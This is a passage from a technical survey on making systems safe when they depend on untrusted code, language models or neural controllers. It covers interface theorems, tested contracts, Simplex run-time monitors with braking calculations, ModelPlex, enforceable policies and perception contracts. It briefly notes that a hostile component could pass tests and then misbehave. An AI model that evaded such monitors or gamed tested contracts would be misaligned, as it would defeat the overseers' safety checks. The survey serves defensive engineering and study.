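which means that every behaviour of the two parts running together has the property. The proof also assumes nothing about the results of input and output operations, so it covers any data that a file or a client might supply.

A second theorem compares hostile code with code that obeys the strong interface. For every C there is a well-behaved C′ such that, for every program P, C[P↓] and C′[P] have the same behaviours. An attacker therefore gains nothing by ignoring the interface. This also protects secrets, because confidentiality depends on comparing runs, for example to see whether the handler can distinguish two with different passwords. The theorem still allows the handler to learn something from whether a check failed, because C′ also has access to the checks.

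If the unverified code starts first and uses the verified code as a library, the theorem guarantees only that the policy holds, which can still be useful. In one example, the unverified code can perform an operation only immediately after the verified code has logged it, and the monitor has to store only the last event.

With SCIO\*, the shop could require that each new refund plus all refunds on record stay within the price. The component's second call for 30 euros would then fail before any money moved. But the supplier would have to write the unverified part in a subset of F\*, or in a small typed language that translates into it, and that part must always terminate. The theorem does not cover a handler that loops forever, which would leave the client without a response. The proofs also do not cover the translation to OCaml that was used to run the experiments.

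### Memory the callee cannot change

A component can also do damage by overwriting the agent's memory, such as the order record. An earlier system for C programs guards against this at run time by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the memory that the callee should leave alone, both before and after the call. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this hashing in languages where a program can reach a memory cell only if it has obtained a reference to it.

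Even there, it is hard to keep track of what the callee can reach. In their example, a verified program stores 42 in a cell called `secret`. It also creates a cell `r` that points to a second cell, and passes `r` to an unverified library, which can then reach both `r` and the second cell. Later the program makes `r` point to a new, third cell, so the library can reach that too. Although the program passed only one reference, the library can keep references to these three cells and overwrite the cells each time the program calls it.

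SecRef\* handles this with labels. Every new cell starts as private, and the programmer can mark it as shareable, which is permanent because the callee may have kept a reference. The verifier checks that shareable cells point only to other shareable cells and that the program passes only shareable cells to unverified code. Cells that the unverified code creates also count as shareable. Since that code cannot forge references, it can never reach a private cell. The verifier can therefore prove that `secret` still contains 42 after any number of calls, so the program does not have to check this at run time. The labels exist only in the proof, not in the compiled program.

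Conditions on shared memory still need run-time checks. Another example is an automatic grader that passes a linked list to a student's sorting function. The student's code cannot change the grade, because it is in a private cell, but the code may not sort the list correctly. After the call, the grader checks that the list is in order, has no cycles and contains the same values as before. For the last check, the grader must also read the list before the call.

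A third label, encapsulated, is for memory that unverified code may change only by calling a verified function. In a guessing game, for example, the player makes each guess by calling a function that adds it to a list, and the proof guarantees that no guess disappears from the list. The shop could store its running total of refunds in the same way. The component could raise the total by calling `refund`, but could not reset it.

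The largest example is a scheduler that runs several unverified threads in turn, each until it returns control. All the threads can write to one shared cell, while the scheduler uses a private cell to record which threads have run, which is next and how many have finished. Andrici and colleagues proved that the order of turns meets a fairness condition, whatever the threads do to the shared cell. A thread that never returned control would prevent the others from running, but SecRef\* assumes that all code terminates.

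SecRef\* has the same two theorems as SCIO\*, but about memory instead of the trace. If the verified program starts first, its postcondition holds with any unverified code that fits the weak interface. If the unverified code starts first, the theorem guarantees only that private memory is safe. The trusted base includes F\*'s type system and module system, and the theorems assume that neither side uses F\*'s command for accepting a statement without proof. SecRef\* does not cover files and networks, SCIO\* does not cover shared memory, and combining the two was still an open problem in 2025.

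### Testing the callee in advance

Another approach is to test the component before the agent runs, write a contract that the tests support, and prove the agent correct assuming the contract holds. This leaves no checks in the running program. Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, automate the whole process, including the search for the contract.

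In their example, a program puts non-negative integers into a set, takes them out again, adds them up and asserts that the sum is not negative. The set comes from a library that is too complex to verify. A learner proposes contracts for the library's functions and loop invariants for the program, and a solver checks whether these are enough to prove the assertion. A test generator then runs the library on many inputs, looking for a violation of the contracts. If it finds one, the learner has to propose contracts that allow the observed behaviour. The tests are essential because the solver could prove any program correct from a contract that no library could satisfy.

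The contracts come in two kinds. A modular contract has to hold however a program uses the library. For example, if the smallest number in the set is at least 0, then so is the number that `remove` returns. A contextual contract has to hold only for the calls this particular program makes, so it can simply state that `remove` never returns a negative number. The test generator looks for violations of a contextual contract by running the program and the library together.

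Uppar and colleagues tried three learners on 43 C++ programs that use libraries of 100 to 3,000 lines:

| Learner | Solved with modular contracts | Solved with contextual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 19 | 21 |
| Decision trees using conditions suggested by a language model | 25 | 28 |
| Language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 38 | 41 |

For comparison, SeaHorn, an automatic verifier that also analyses the library, could handle only 7 of the 43. The researchers judged all the contracts correct, partly by hand and partly with a solver, and another 30 minutes of testing per contract found no violations. This result is better than the test coverage alone would suggest, because the tests exercised only about half of the branches on average.

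If the tests miss a case, the proof can rely on a false contract. Suppose a program repeatedly adds random numbers from 1 to 10 to a counter, and inserts a negative number into the set only if the counter ends at exactly 1,729. Tests will almost never reach that case, so the contextual contract that `remove` never returns a negative number passes them, and the solver proves a false assertion. Uppar and colleagues built 30 similar faulty programs, and ordinary testing found none of the faults. With contextual contracts, their method declared 11 of the 30 correct. With modular contracts, it accepted none, because the test generator can put negative numbers into the set itself. They caution that the faults were artificial.

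A run-time check would have stopped the faulty program when `remove` returned the negative number. Advance testing also does not protect against a hostile supplier, whose component could behave well in every test and then misbehave in use. For the refund agent, advance testing is therefore best used in addition to the run-time checks, so that the shop can learn beforehand how often a component would fail them.

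### When the callee is a model

A language model may answer the same complaint differently each time. Run-time checks still work, but the agent must use the value it checked. If it asked the model for an amount, checked it, and asked again when making the payment, the second amount would be unchecked. Varying answers are a bigger problem for advance testing, because a model that passes a test may later fail on the same input. Uppar and colleagues assume that repeating a test gives the same result, and fix all random seeds to ensure this.

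Models usually return text, which cannot contain a reference to the agent's memory, so the sharing problem that SecRef\* solves does not arise with the model itself. A function like `refund` becomes a tool, and its contract works as before. The model is responsible for the amount, and the agent is responsible for the tool's result. In SCIO\*, the type system prevents the handler from reaching any operation outside the monitored library. With a model, the known code that turns text into tool calls must enforce this restriction instead.

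The agent can call a model again after a failed check, and blame helps decide when to do so. If the model proposed 40 euros, the agent can report the limit and ask for another amount. If `refund` itself returned a wrong total, asking the model again will not help. Uppar and colleagues retried their language-model learner by sending back the counterexample each time a proposed contract failed. For a program that manages a queue of waiting processes, finding a modular contract took up to 13 rounds with the test generator. On the five programs where the model found no working modular contract, it went through 15 rounds. An agent that asks again therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a safe response when it reaches that limit, like the web server's error message.

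## Run-time assurance for neural controllers

If a car's control program halts at a failed check, the car keeps moving. At 10 m/s, it would hit a wall 11 metres away in just over a second. Engineers who let neural networks steer vehicles and aircraft therefore have to arrange for something else to take control when a check fails. This practice is called run-time assurance, and it depends on premise 3, which requires that what happens after a rejection also keeps the specification.

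### The Simplex architecture

Most run-time assurance follows the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues. According to Crenshaw (2008), the architecture in Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" combines a high-performance subsystem with a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller can be an unverified neural network. The high-assurance controller is a fallback simple enough to prove correct. A monitor passes on the network's commands as long as the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

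Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare run-time assurance to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. They also point out that it is easy to design a safe monitor, because it can always use the fallback. The difficulty is to leave the network in control as much as possible without ever switching too late.

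Catching an error late does less harm in ordinary software. A program can run a fast but unproved sorting routine, check the result, and, if the check fails, run a proved bubble sort on the original list, losing only time. A car's monitor has to reject a bad command before the car carries it out, because the car cannot return to its earlier state.

### Recoverable states

The monitor needs to know from which states the fallback can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this exactly. Let f(s, u) be the state one time step after s if the system carries out command u, and let β(s) be the command that the fallback would give in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states such that

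- no state in R is unsafe, and
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

A state is recoverable if it is in R. If the fallback takes over in such a state and stays in control, the system never becomes unsafe. The monitor carries out the network's command u only if f(s, u) is in R, and uses β(s) otherwise. Both options lead to a state in R, so a system that starts in R remains there whatever the network outputs. R plays the same role as the loop invariant in the refund agent's loop.

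Suppose a car drives towards a wall at v = 10 m/s. The network can accelerate by at most a = 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every T = 0.1 s. Braking to a stop from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 10 m at this speed, so the car's state is recoverable if its distance d to the wall is at least 10 m.

The monitor must allow for more than 10 m, because it will not check again for a tenth of a second and the network might accelerate all that time. The car would then travel vT + aT²/2 = 1.01 m and reach v + aT = 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.2²/10 = 10.404 m. The network may therefore act only if

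d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 1 + 0.01 + 10.404 ≈ 11.4 m.

| Distance at the check | Who controls the car | State 0.1 s later | Where the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | The network, which accelerates fully | 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s | 0.59 m before the wall |
| 11 m | The fallback, which brakes | 10.03 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s | 1 m before the wall |

In the first row, the next check fails because at 10.2 m/s the network would need about 11.8 m and only 10.99 m remain. The fallback then brakes and stops the car in 10.40 m. In the second row, the fallback brakes at once and stops the car in 10 of the 11 m. If the network had kept control at 11 m and accelerated, the car would have needed 10.40 m to brake with only 9.99 m left, and would have hit the wall at about 2 m/s.

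A car that needs 10 m to brake from 10 m/s has not yet crashed when it is 9 m from a wall, but it can no longer stop in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error, because a monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set intervenes too late. The paper distinguishes three nested sets: the safe states, the recoverable states, and the states in which the monitor does not intervene. For the car at 10 m/s, these sets begin at 0, 10 and 11.4 m from the wall, respectively.

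### Comparison with gradual verification

The inequality for the car is the weakest precondition that guarantees a recoverable state after a tenth of a second of any permitted driving. Gradual C0 derives such conditions from program statements alone, but here one of the "statements" is a physical movement, so the monitor's designer needs equations of motion as well as code. The monitor then checks what state an output would lead to and what the brakes could do from there.

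The monitor's formula includes the fallback's braking power b, which links premise 2 to premise 3. If the brakes wear down to 4 m/s², the check accepts commands from which the fallback can no longer recover. In the refund agent, by contrast, the 30-euro limit is correct regardless of what the shop does after a rejection.

The other difference, shown in the opening example, is that a failed `assert` in Gradual C0 ends the program, while run-time assurance needs "a backup and switching condition, not simply an alarm" (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). The safe backup depends on the machine. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can fly to the nearest landing site. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it might circle until a person intervenes.

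### A fallback without a proof

Those last examples come from Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They observe that there is no direct way to construct a proved fallback and a matching monitor for systems with nonlinear physics. Their architecture also checks the fallback's plans at run time, so the fallback needs no proof.

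The monitor always keeps one stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe. This means that the system stays within its limits while it carries out the plan, and also if it then repeats the last command forever. For the car, such a plan could be to brake until it stands still and then stay there. At every step:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
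2. An unverified planner adds further commands to make a complete plan that starts with the proposed one.
3. The monitor simulates the new plan. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the monitor keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

The safety theorem assumes only that the first stored plan is permanently safe and that the monitor never accepts a plan that is not. The proof is by induction, since a permanently safe plan can only be replaced by another. Both the controller and the planner may be wrong, or fail to answer, in which case the system continues with the stored plan.

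A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called transparency. The system always carries out the controller's own commands if three conditions hold: every command of the controller leaves some permanently safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan.

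In the first study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 apart. In a run with seven robots, at step 11 the planner produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected new plans ten times, but all the robots reached their targets and never came closer than 1.724.

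The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft, all flying towards the centre of a circle. The planner relied on neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. A distance under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor set to 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under the monitor, which made the pilots' routes much longer. With fifteen aircraft under the monitor, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

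Without the proof, the monitor has to simulate whole plans while the system is running. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one F-16. The controller chose a new strategy every two seconds, so a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each of fifteen aircraft between decisions. If the monitor runs out of time, the stored plan still keeps the aircraft safe, but the controller no longer influences the flight. The monitor's predictions also have to be right. In this study, they came from the same equations as the simulated aircraft, but no monitor has the exact equations for a real aircraft in flight.

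Testing a trajectory that begins with the main controller's command and ends with the backup has become standard. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of methods that rely on a backup controller, and two of them, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, use this test. In that paper, a backup controller must bring the system into a smaller set of states within a fixed time, without leaving the safe set on the way, and must then be able to keep it there. For the car, the smaller set consists of the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

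### Handing control back

In the original Simplex systems, the fallback stayed in control until somebody switched the main controller back on by hand, so one bad command could end a mission. Neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically and retrains it while the fallback is running.

The main difficulty in returning control to the network is that control may switch back and forth. Phan and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The rover must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for objects that stick out between its sensors' lines of sight. Braking from top speed takes 0.2 m, so at that speed the rule takes control from the network when its next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves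 room for five more time steps at top speed. The usual check applies again as soon as the network regains control, so this extra distance affects how often control switches, but not safety.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum waiting time instead, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. The controllers steer a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide, and the robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. The monitor predicts the robot's state one step ahead and switches to a conventional path-following controller if that controller could not keep the robot within the limit from there. In simulation, the robot performed about as well as with the best existing controllers. The field tests were preliminary.

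While the fallback drives Phan and colleagues' rover, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out. A simulation works out where each command would have led, and the training program heavily penalizes any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and those 456 provided about 71,000 training updates. The team then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training achieved less. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller where they are arranged differently.

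A related experiment with an inverted pendulum shows why the penalty matters. One way to keep training safe is to replace each unrecoverable command with a safe one and let the network learn from the replacement. Networks trained this way still gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalised for their own bad commands gave none. A network trained only with a monitor correcting its commands may never learn to act safely without one.

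The third system was an artificial pancreas, a controller that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot remove insulin once it has been given, so the fallback turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early. The resulting network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

The artificial pancreas also shows how a fallback can satisfy only part of a specification. Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Phan and colleagues count a state as recoverable if blood sugar cannot fall below 4 once the pump is off, but turning off the pump cannot correct levels above 11. The lower limit is more urgent because the controller cannot undo too large a dose of insulin, but premise 3 does not hold for the full range.

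### Monitors derived from a proved model

The inequality for the car is short enough to derive by hand, though it would be easy to forget that the car may speed up between two checks. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, generate such conditions from a proof. They describe the controller and the physics together as one program in differential dynamic logic, which resembles Hoare's logic but allows differential equations as program steps. The statement to prove usually has the form

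Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe holds however many times the controller acts and the physical system responds. Ctrl describes everything a controller is allowed to do. For the car, it would allow full braking at any time, and any acceleration up to 2 m/s² when the inequality holds. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within this description, on trips of any length.

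Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a water tank with capacity m and current level x, where the controller acts at least every ε seconds. The permitted inflow f satisfies −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, in litres per second, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. A monitor for the safety condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m itself would be simpler, but it would detect an overflow only after it had happened.

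ModelPlex turns the proved program into formulas of plain arithmetic, which a monitor can evaluate quickly. Each step of the conversion is itself a proof step. There are three kinds of monitor:

- The controller monitor tests whether the proved description allows the command. If not, a default command with a safety proof replaces it.
- The model monitor tests whether the system has moved as the equations predict. If it has not, the proof no longer applies to this run and the fallback takes over.
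- The prediction monitor tests whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system deviates from the equations by up to a stated amount.

The second and third go beyond Simplex, whose monitor relies on the equations being correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and ran the result on robots. This removes the compiler problem that Dafny has. The main remaining assumption is that the equations match the physical world, which the monitors check while the robot runs.

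Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car on a motorway lane with another car ahead or behind. Their proof covers reaction times and braking power that vary within known bounds. They point out that a monitor can overwrite any command that violates the resulting formula, a shield can restrict the network's choice to commands that satisfy it, or a solver can try to prove that the network always satisfies it.

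### Proving that the network needs no check

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed the third use. The network does not have to satisfy the monitor's formula in every conceivable state, only in those that the system can reach while it is safe. If I is the invariant from the safety proof and M is the formula of the controller monitor, the property to prove about the network is

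I → M.

For the car, I is d ≥ v²/(2b). The solver would have to show that in every state that satisfies I, the network either brakes fully or chooses an acceleration that still lets the fallback stop the car. If it succeeds, the safety proof applies to the car with this network in control, and the controller monitor is no longer needed.

This resembles the crosswind proof of Daggitt and colleagues, but there the condition on the network was linear. Here, braking distance grows with the square of speed, and standard network solvers cannot handle squares. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curves with straight lines, divide the inputs into regions, and give each region to a standard solver. When that solver finds a counterexample, a second solver checks it against the exact formula, because the approximation may have introduced it. Their way of dividing the inputs greatly reduces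 the number of queries. In an aircraft example, their method needed 19,000, while naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

That example was a set of networks, each with 270 neurons, that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The researchers studied encounters with an aircraft in level flight and treated each of the eight possible previous pieces of advice as a separate case. In two cases they proved that the advice never leads to a near collision, though they excluded the message that there is no conflict. Each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs where the advice is unsafe. In one unsafe encounter, the network tells the pilot to climb, then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, the researchers found counterexamples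 in the first two cases as well.

A smaller study of a network that steers an airship in changing wind had a similar outcome. The network performed very well on average, but it was provably unsafe over large parts of its input range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts, a problem that ordinary testing had not revealed.

The 270-neuron networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues could verify, and they described this as the frontier for properties that must hold over the whole input range. For much larger networks, a run-time check remains the practical choice. The proof is most valuable where premise 3 fails because no good fallback exists, since a system whose network can never give a bad command does not need a fallback. The model monitor should stay in either case, because a proof about the network does not show that the brakes still work.

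### Errors in sensors, models and timing

A monitor has to allow for errors in its measurements. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m and its speedometer by 0.2 m/s, the monitor has to assume that the car is 0.3 m closer and 0.2 m/s faster than measured. At a measured speed of 10 m/s, this raises the limit from 11.4 m to about 12.1 m, so a distance reading of 12 m no longer passes.

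For more complicated systems, the monitor can compute the set of all states compatible with the sensor readings and follow the whole set forward in time. Mehmood and colleagues did this for their seven robots, whose positions and velocities make up 28 variables. The computation took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances to the movement. Musau and colleagues used such sets on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, and switched to the fallback whenever the car's set overlapped with an obstacle or with another car's set. They assumed that the other car would keep its speed and direction during the short prediction period, so the guarantee does not apply if it swerves. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) presents a version of ModelPlex for systems whose state the sensors measure only in part.

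All this requires a known bound on the error. No margin in the inequality will help if a camera system misses the wall entirely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that learned perception and a safety component work together before any controller acts. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still use Simplex as the last layer of protection in their plan for vehicles and drones that rely on large pretrained models. They want perception components to output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact.

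Errors in the equations of motion are harder to notice in advance. If rain reduces the braking power from 5 to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 11 m from the wall needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. A model monitor would detect the error after the first tenth of a second, when the speed is 9.6 m/s instead of 9.5, but by then it is too late to avoid the collision. Prebet and colleagues address this by proving safety for the weakest braking that the car might have. With b = 4, the limit for the network rises to 14.0 m. Mitsch and Platzer say that some such bound is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee anything about a system that may differ from its model without limit. A broken part can exceed the bound, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may then fail, because its fallback was designed for the undamaged machine. RSimplex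 is designed for software and physical failures that occur together.

Prebet and colleagues also ran into model error, because the simulator in which their networks had been trained did not match the written specification of the motorway. They tried to fix the inconsistencies but still found many situations in which the trained networks behaved unsafely.

The interval between checks is another assumption. If the car's monitor ran every half second instead of every tenth, the network would need 17.4 m. Neural networks often run on ordinary operating systems, where response times vary. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the network under Linux and put the monitor and the fallback in an isolated partition of the same chip, with predictable timing and control of the sensors and motors. The fallback takes over if the network's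 answer is late or bad. The isolation also supports premise 4, since an attacker who breaks into the Linux side cannot reach the motors directly. The researchers tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a rover.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learned controller chooses how long to wait until the next check. The monitor predicts the state at the end of that wait. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the monitor uses the fallback's command and the shortest possible wait. The threshold is below the point where the fallback would need more force than the motor can supply. The proof is for a linear approximation of the physics.

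### Over-cautious switching

Each of these margins makes the monitor intervene earlier. To allow for both the wet road and the sensor errors, the monitor would take control from the car's network more than 14 m from the wall, although the car needs only 10 m to stop on a dry road. A monitor that intervenes too often wastes the abilities that led the engineers to choose a neural network.

Part of the caution is easy to remove. The 11.4 m limit is calculated for the hardest acceleration the network can command, but the monitor can use the acceleration actually commanded in place of a in the inequality. At 11 m, a command to keep a constant speed needs 1 m for the next tenth of a second and 10 m for braking, so the command just passes.

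When a command fails the check, full braking may be stronger than necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts switching to a backup with filters that change the command as little as possible. At 11 m, such a filter would reduce the network's commanded acceleration from 2 m/s² to 0 and leave the car rolling. Networks that choose from a list of actions usually assign each one a probability, and the shield described by Prebet and colleagues selects the most probable action that the formula allows. Retraining also helps, as it did with the rover, because a network that rarely gives unrecoverable commands is rarely overridden.

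These measures still keep a system away from the limits of its abilities, which is where racing cars and rescue robots are most useful and where the equations are least reliable. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, respond by certifying only the recovery. Their fallback follows a reference path, and they compute a tube of states around the path from which the fallback is certain to return to it. If the switch happens at time τ anywhere inside the tube, the distance D to the reference path shrinks at least exponentially:

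D(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) D(τ), with γ > 0.

Here D is a constructed measure of distance. A further theorem covers disturbances and model error. The main controller needs no certificate, and the monitor leaves its commands unchanged until the switch. The monitor predicts the movement under both controllers and chooses a switching time while the system is still inside the tube. Any switching time that meets the constraints is safe, so a poor choice can only reduce performance.

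In simulated quadrotor flights among obstacles with uncertain positions, this approach outperformed filters that adjust each command. Berrueta and colleagues then installed it in a full-size IndyNXT racing car. The main controller drove an aggressive line in the rain, at the limit of the tyres' grip, and the fallback repeatedly brought the car back under control.

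## Which specifications can be checked at a model's interface

The car's monitor can test its inequality because it receives the distance, the speed and the command as numbers. Engineers would also like to require that a camera network's distance estimate be accurate, that a refund not depend on the customer's name, that a model's errors be rare, and that a letter to a customer not mislead. Premise 2 requires a check that accepts only outputs that meet the contract, and for some of these conditions no such check exists, however much computing power the monitor has.

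The monitor can often test a condition S that it can compute in place of the contract C. If S implies C, premise 2 still holds, and the only drawback is that the monitor rejects some good outputs. If S implies C only under an assumption about the world, that assumption becomes part of the trusted base. If S merely makes C likely, some bad outputs will pass, and the safety argument yields a probability instead of a guarantee.

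### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave an exact description of the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Schneider's monitor observes the program's actions one at a time and remembers the earlier ones. Its only power is to stop the program. According to the summary by Basin (2012), such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A set P of permitted runs is a safety property if

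for every run σ outside P, some finite beginning u of σ has no continuation in P.

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The monitor stops the program just before that moment. "The agent never pays more than 30 euros" is a safety property because once a payment breaks the rule, no later action can undo the violation.

Later researchers studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. They modelled these monitors as edit automata and proved that such monitors can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. A language-model agent's monitor can usually suppress and insert actions too, since the known code can drop a tool call, delay it or make one itself.

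### Conditions on a single output

The refund check 0 ≤ r ≤ 30 is the easiest case because the monitor has every number in the formula. The check and the contract are therefore the same condition, and premise 2 depends only on reading r correctly. Contracts on single model calls mostly consist of conditions like this.

The monitor still cannot check some conditions on a single output. Suppose the shop asks the model to write a script that calculates the month's refunds, and the contract requires the script to finish on every input. No program can decide this for all scripts, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The monitor can instead check a weaker condition by running the script in isolation on this month's data and stopping it after ten seconds. Any script that passes has finished on the data the shop needs, and the only correct scripts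 the check rejects are those that take longer than ten seconds.

### Conditions on the history

A rule such as "no refund before a lookup" restricts the sequence of actions. To enforce it, the monitor keeps a set L, initially empty, of the order numbers that the agent has looked up. A successful lookup of order n adds n to L, and the monitor allows a refund on order n only if n is in L. The rule is a safety property, and this check is exact. Several systems from 2026 enforce such rules on tool calls.

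Even if the agent follows the rule, the figure it looked up may be out of date when it pays, because an employee may have paid a refund on the same order in the meantime, as a second copy of the agent could. A stricter rule would allow a refund only if nobody had paid one since the lookup. The monitor can enforce that rule only if the employee's payments also appear in its trace. Otherwise, the known code has to lock the order and repeat the lookup immediately before paying.

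### Obligations to act later

"Every refund must eventually appear in the ledger" is not a safety property, because a missing entry could always be added later, so a violation never becomes final. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this property, since stopping the program prevents it from writing the entry.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule in two ways. When the agent requests a refund, the automaton can hold the request until the agent has also submitted the ledger entry and then carry out both, or it can write the entry itself.

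"Every complaint gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation is final once the 24 hours are over. Stopping the agent does not prevent a violation, since the clock keeps running. Later work on Schneider's theory therefore distinguishes the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. To enforce a deadline, the monitor has to act early. If sending a standard reply takes up to a minute, the monitor must start sending it within 23 hours and 59 minutes of the complaint.

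This works only for actions that the known code can carry out by itself. Suppose the rule is that every complaint must eventually be resolved to the customer's satisfaction. The monitor can send a standard letter or pass the case to an employee, but it cannot produce a solution. It can ensure that the case is handed over by a certain time, but the customer's satisfaction depends on people and models outside its control.

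### Claims about the world

Suppose the car estimates its distance to the wall with a camera and a neural network, and the contract requires the estimate to be within 1 m of the true distance. If the network outputs 13 m, the output meets the contract when the wall is 12.5 m away but violates it when the wall is 10.5 m away. The output is the same in both cases, so no test of the output alone can distinguish them. To check the contract, a monitor would need the true distance, which is what the camera and network are there to estimate.

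In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) assume that engineers have already used an invariant to prove the controller safe with perfect perception. They then specify which perception errors are acceptable with a perception contract, a relation between the true value g and the estimate ĝ. The contract may include a pair (g, ĝ) only if, in every state that satisfies the invariant and has the true value g, the controller keeps the system within the invariant when it acts on ĝ.

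At 10 m/s, the car's invariant requires at least 10 m to the wall, and the monitor lets the network accelerate if the distance is at least 11.4 m. One possible perception contract for this speed is

g ≥ 11.4 or ĝ < 11.4.

A reading of 60 m is harmless when the wall is 100 m away, but an error of only 20 cm is harmful when the reading is 11.5 m and the wall is 11.3 m away. Requiring accuracy within 1 m was therefore too strict in most places and too lax near the threshold.

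The main theorem concerns the closed loop, in which the camera's estimate determines the command and the command determines what the camera records next. The system is safe if three conditions hold: the invariant proves safety with perfect perception in a model of the environment, the model allows everything the real environment can do, and every estimate during operation satisfies the perception contract. The proof is by induction. Each step starts within the invariant, and an estimate that satisfies the contract cannot lead out of it.

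Standard tools can prove the condition about the invariant, but nobody can prove the condition about the estimates, because no formal description specifies which camera images correspond to which true distances. Astorga and colleagues therefore test it. Their tool searches for a contract that includes all the safe estimates in a set of labelled images. A learner proposes a contract in the form of a decision tree, and a solver searches for a permitted pair that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learner proposes another contract.

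They applied the tool to a simulated vehicle that follows a lane, using 24,144 images divided into 40 regions by the vehicle's position and heading. In the best configuration, the tool found a contract for every region. On new simulated drives, the contracts classified 99.9 per cent of the estimates correctly in regions where all the training images had been safe, and between 80 and 89 per cent in the others. When the vehicle was at the edge of the lane and facing outwards, its network often failed, and the controller drove it off the road.

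On a test track with position sensors, a monitor can compare each estimate with the true position in about 3 milliseconds. This can reveal errors before they do any harm. In one case the network detected only two lanes of a three-lane road, so the vehicle misjudged which lane it was in and did not steer back. It still satisfied the invariant at low speed, but the same mistake would have violated it at higher speed. The estimate violates the perception contract at either speed. On an ordinary road, the monitor cannot evaluate the contract because it does not have the true position.

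Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, deal with the missing value by turning the contract around. If M(x) is the set of outputs that the network may give in state x, then

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

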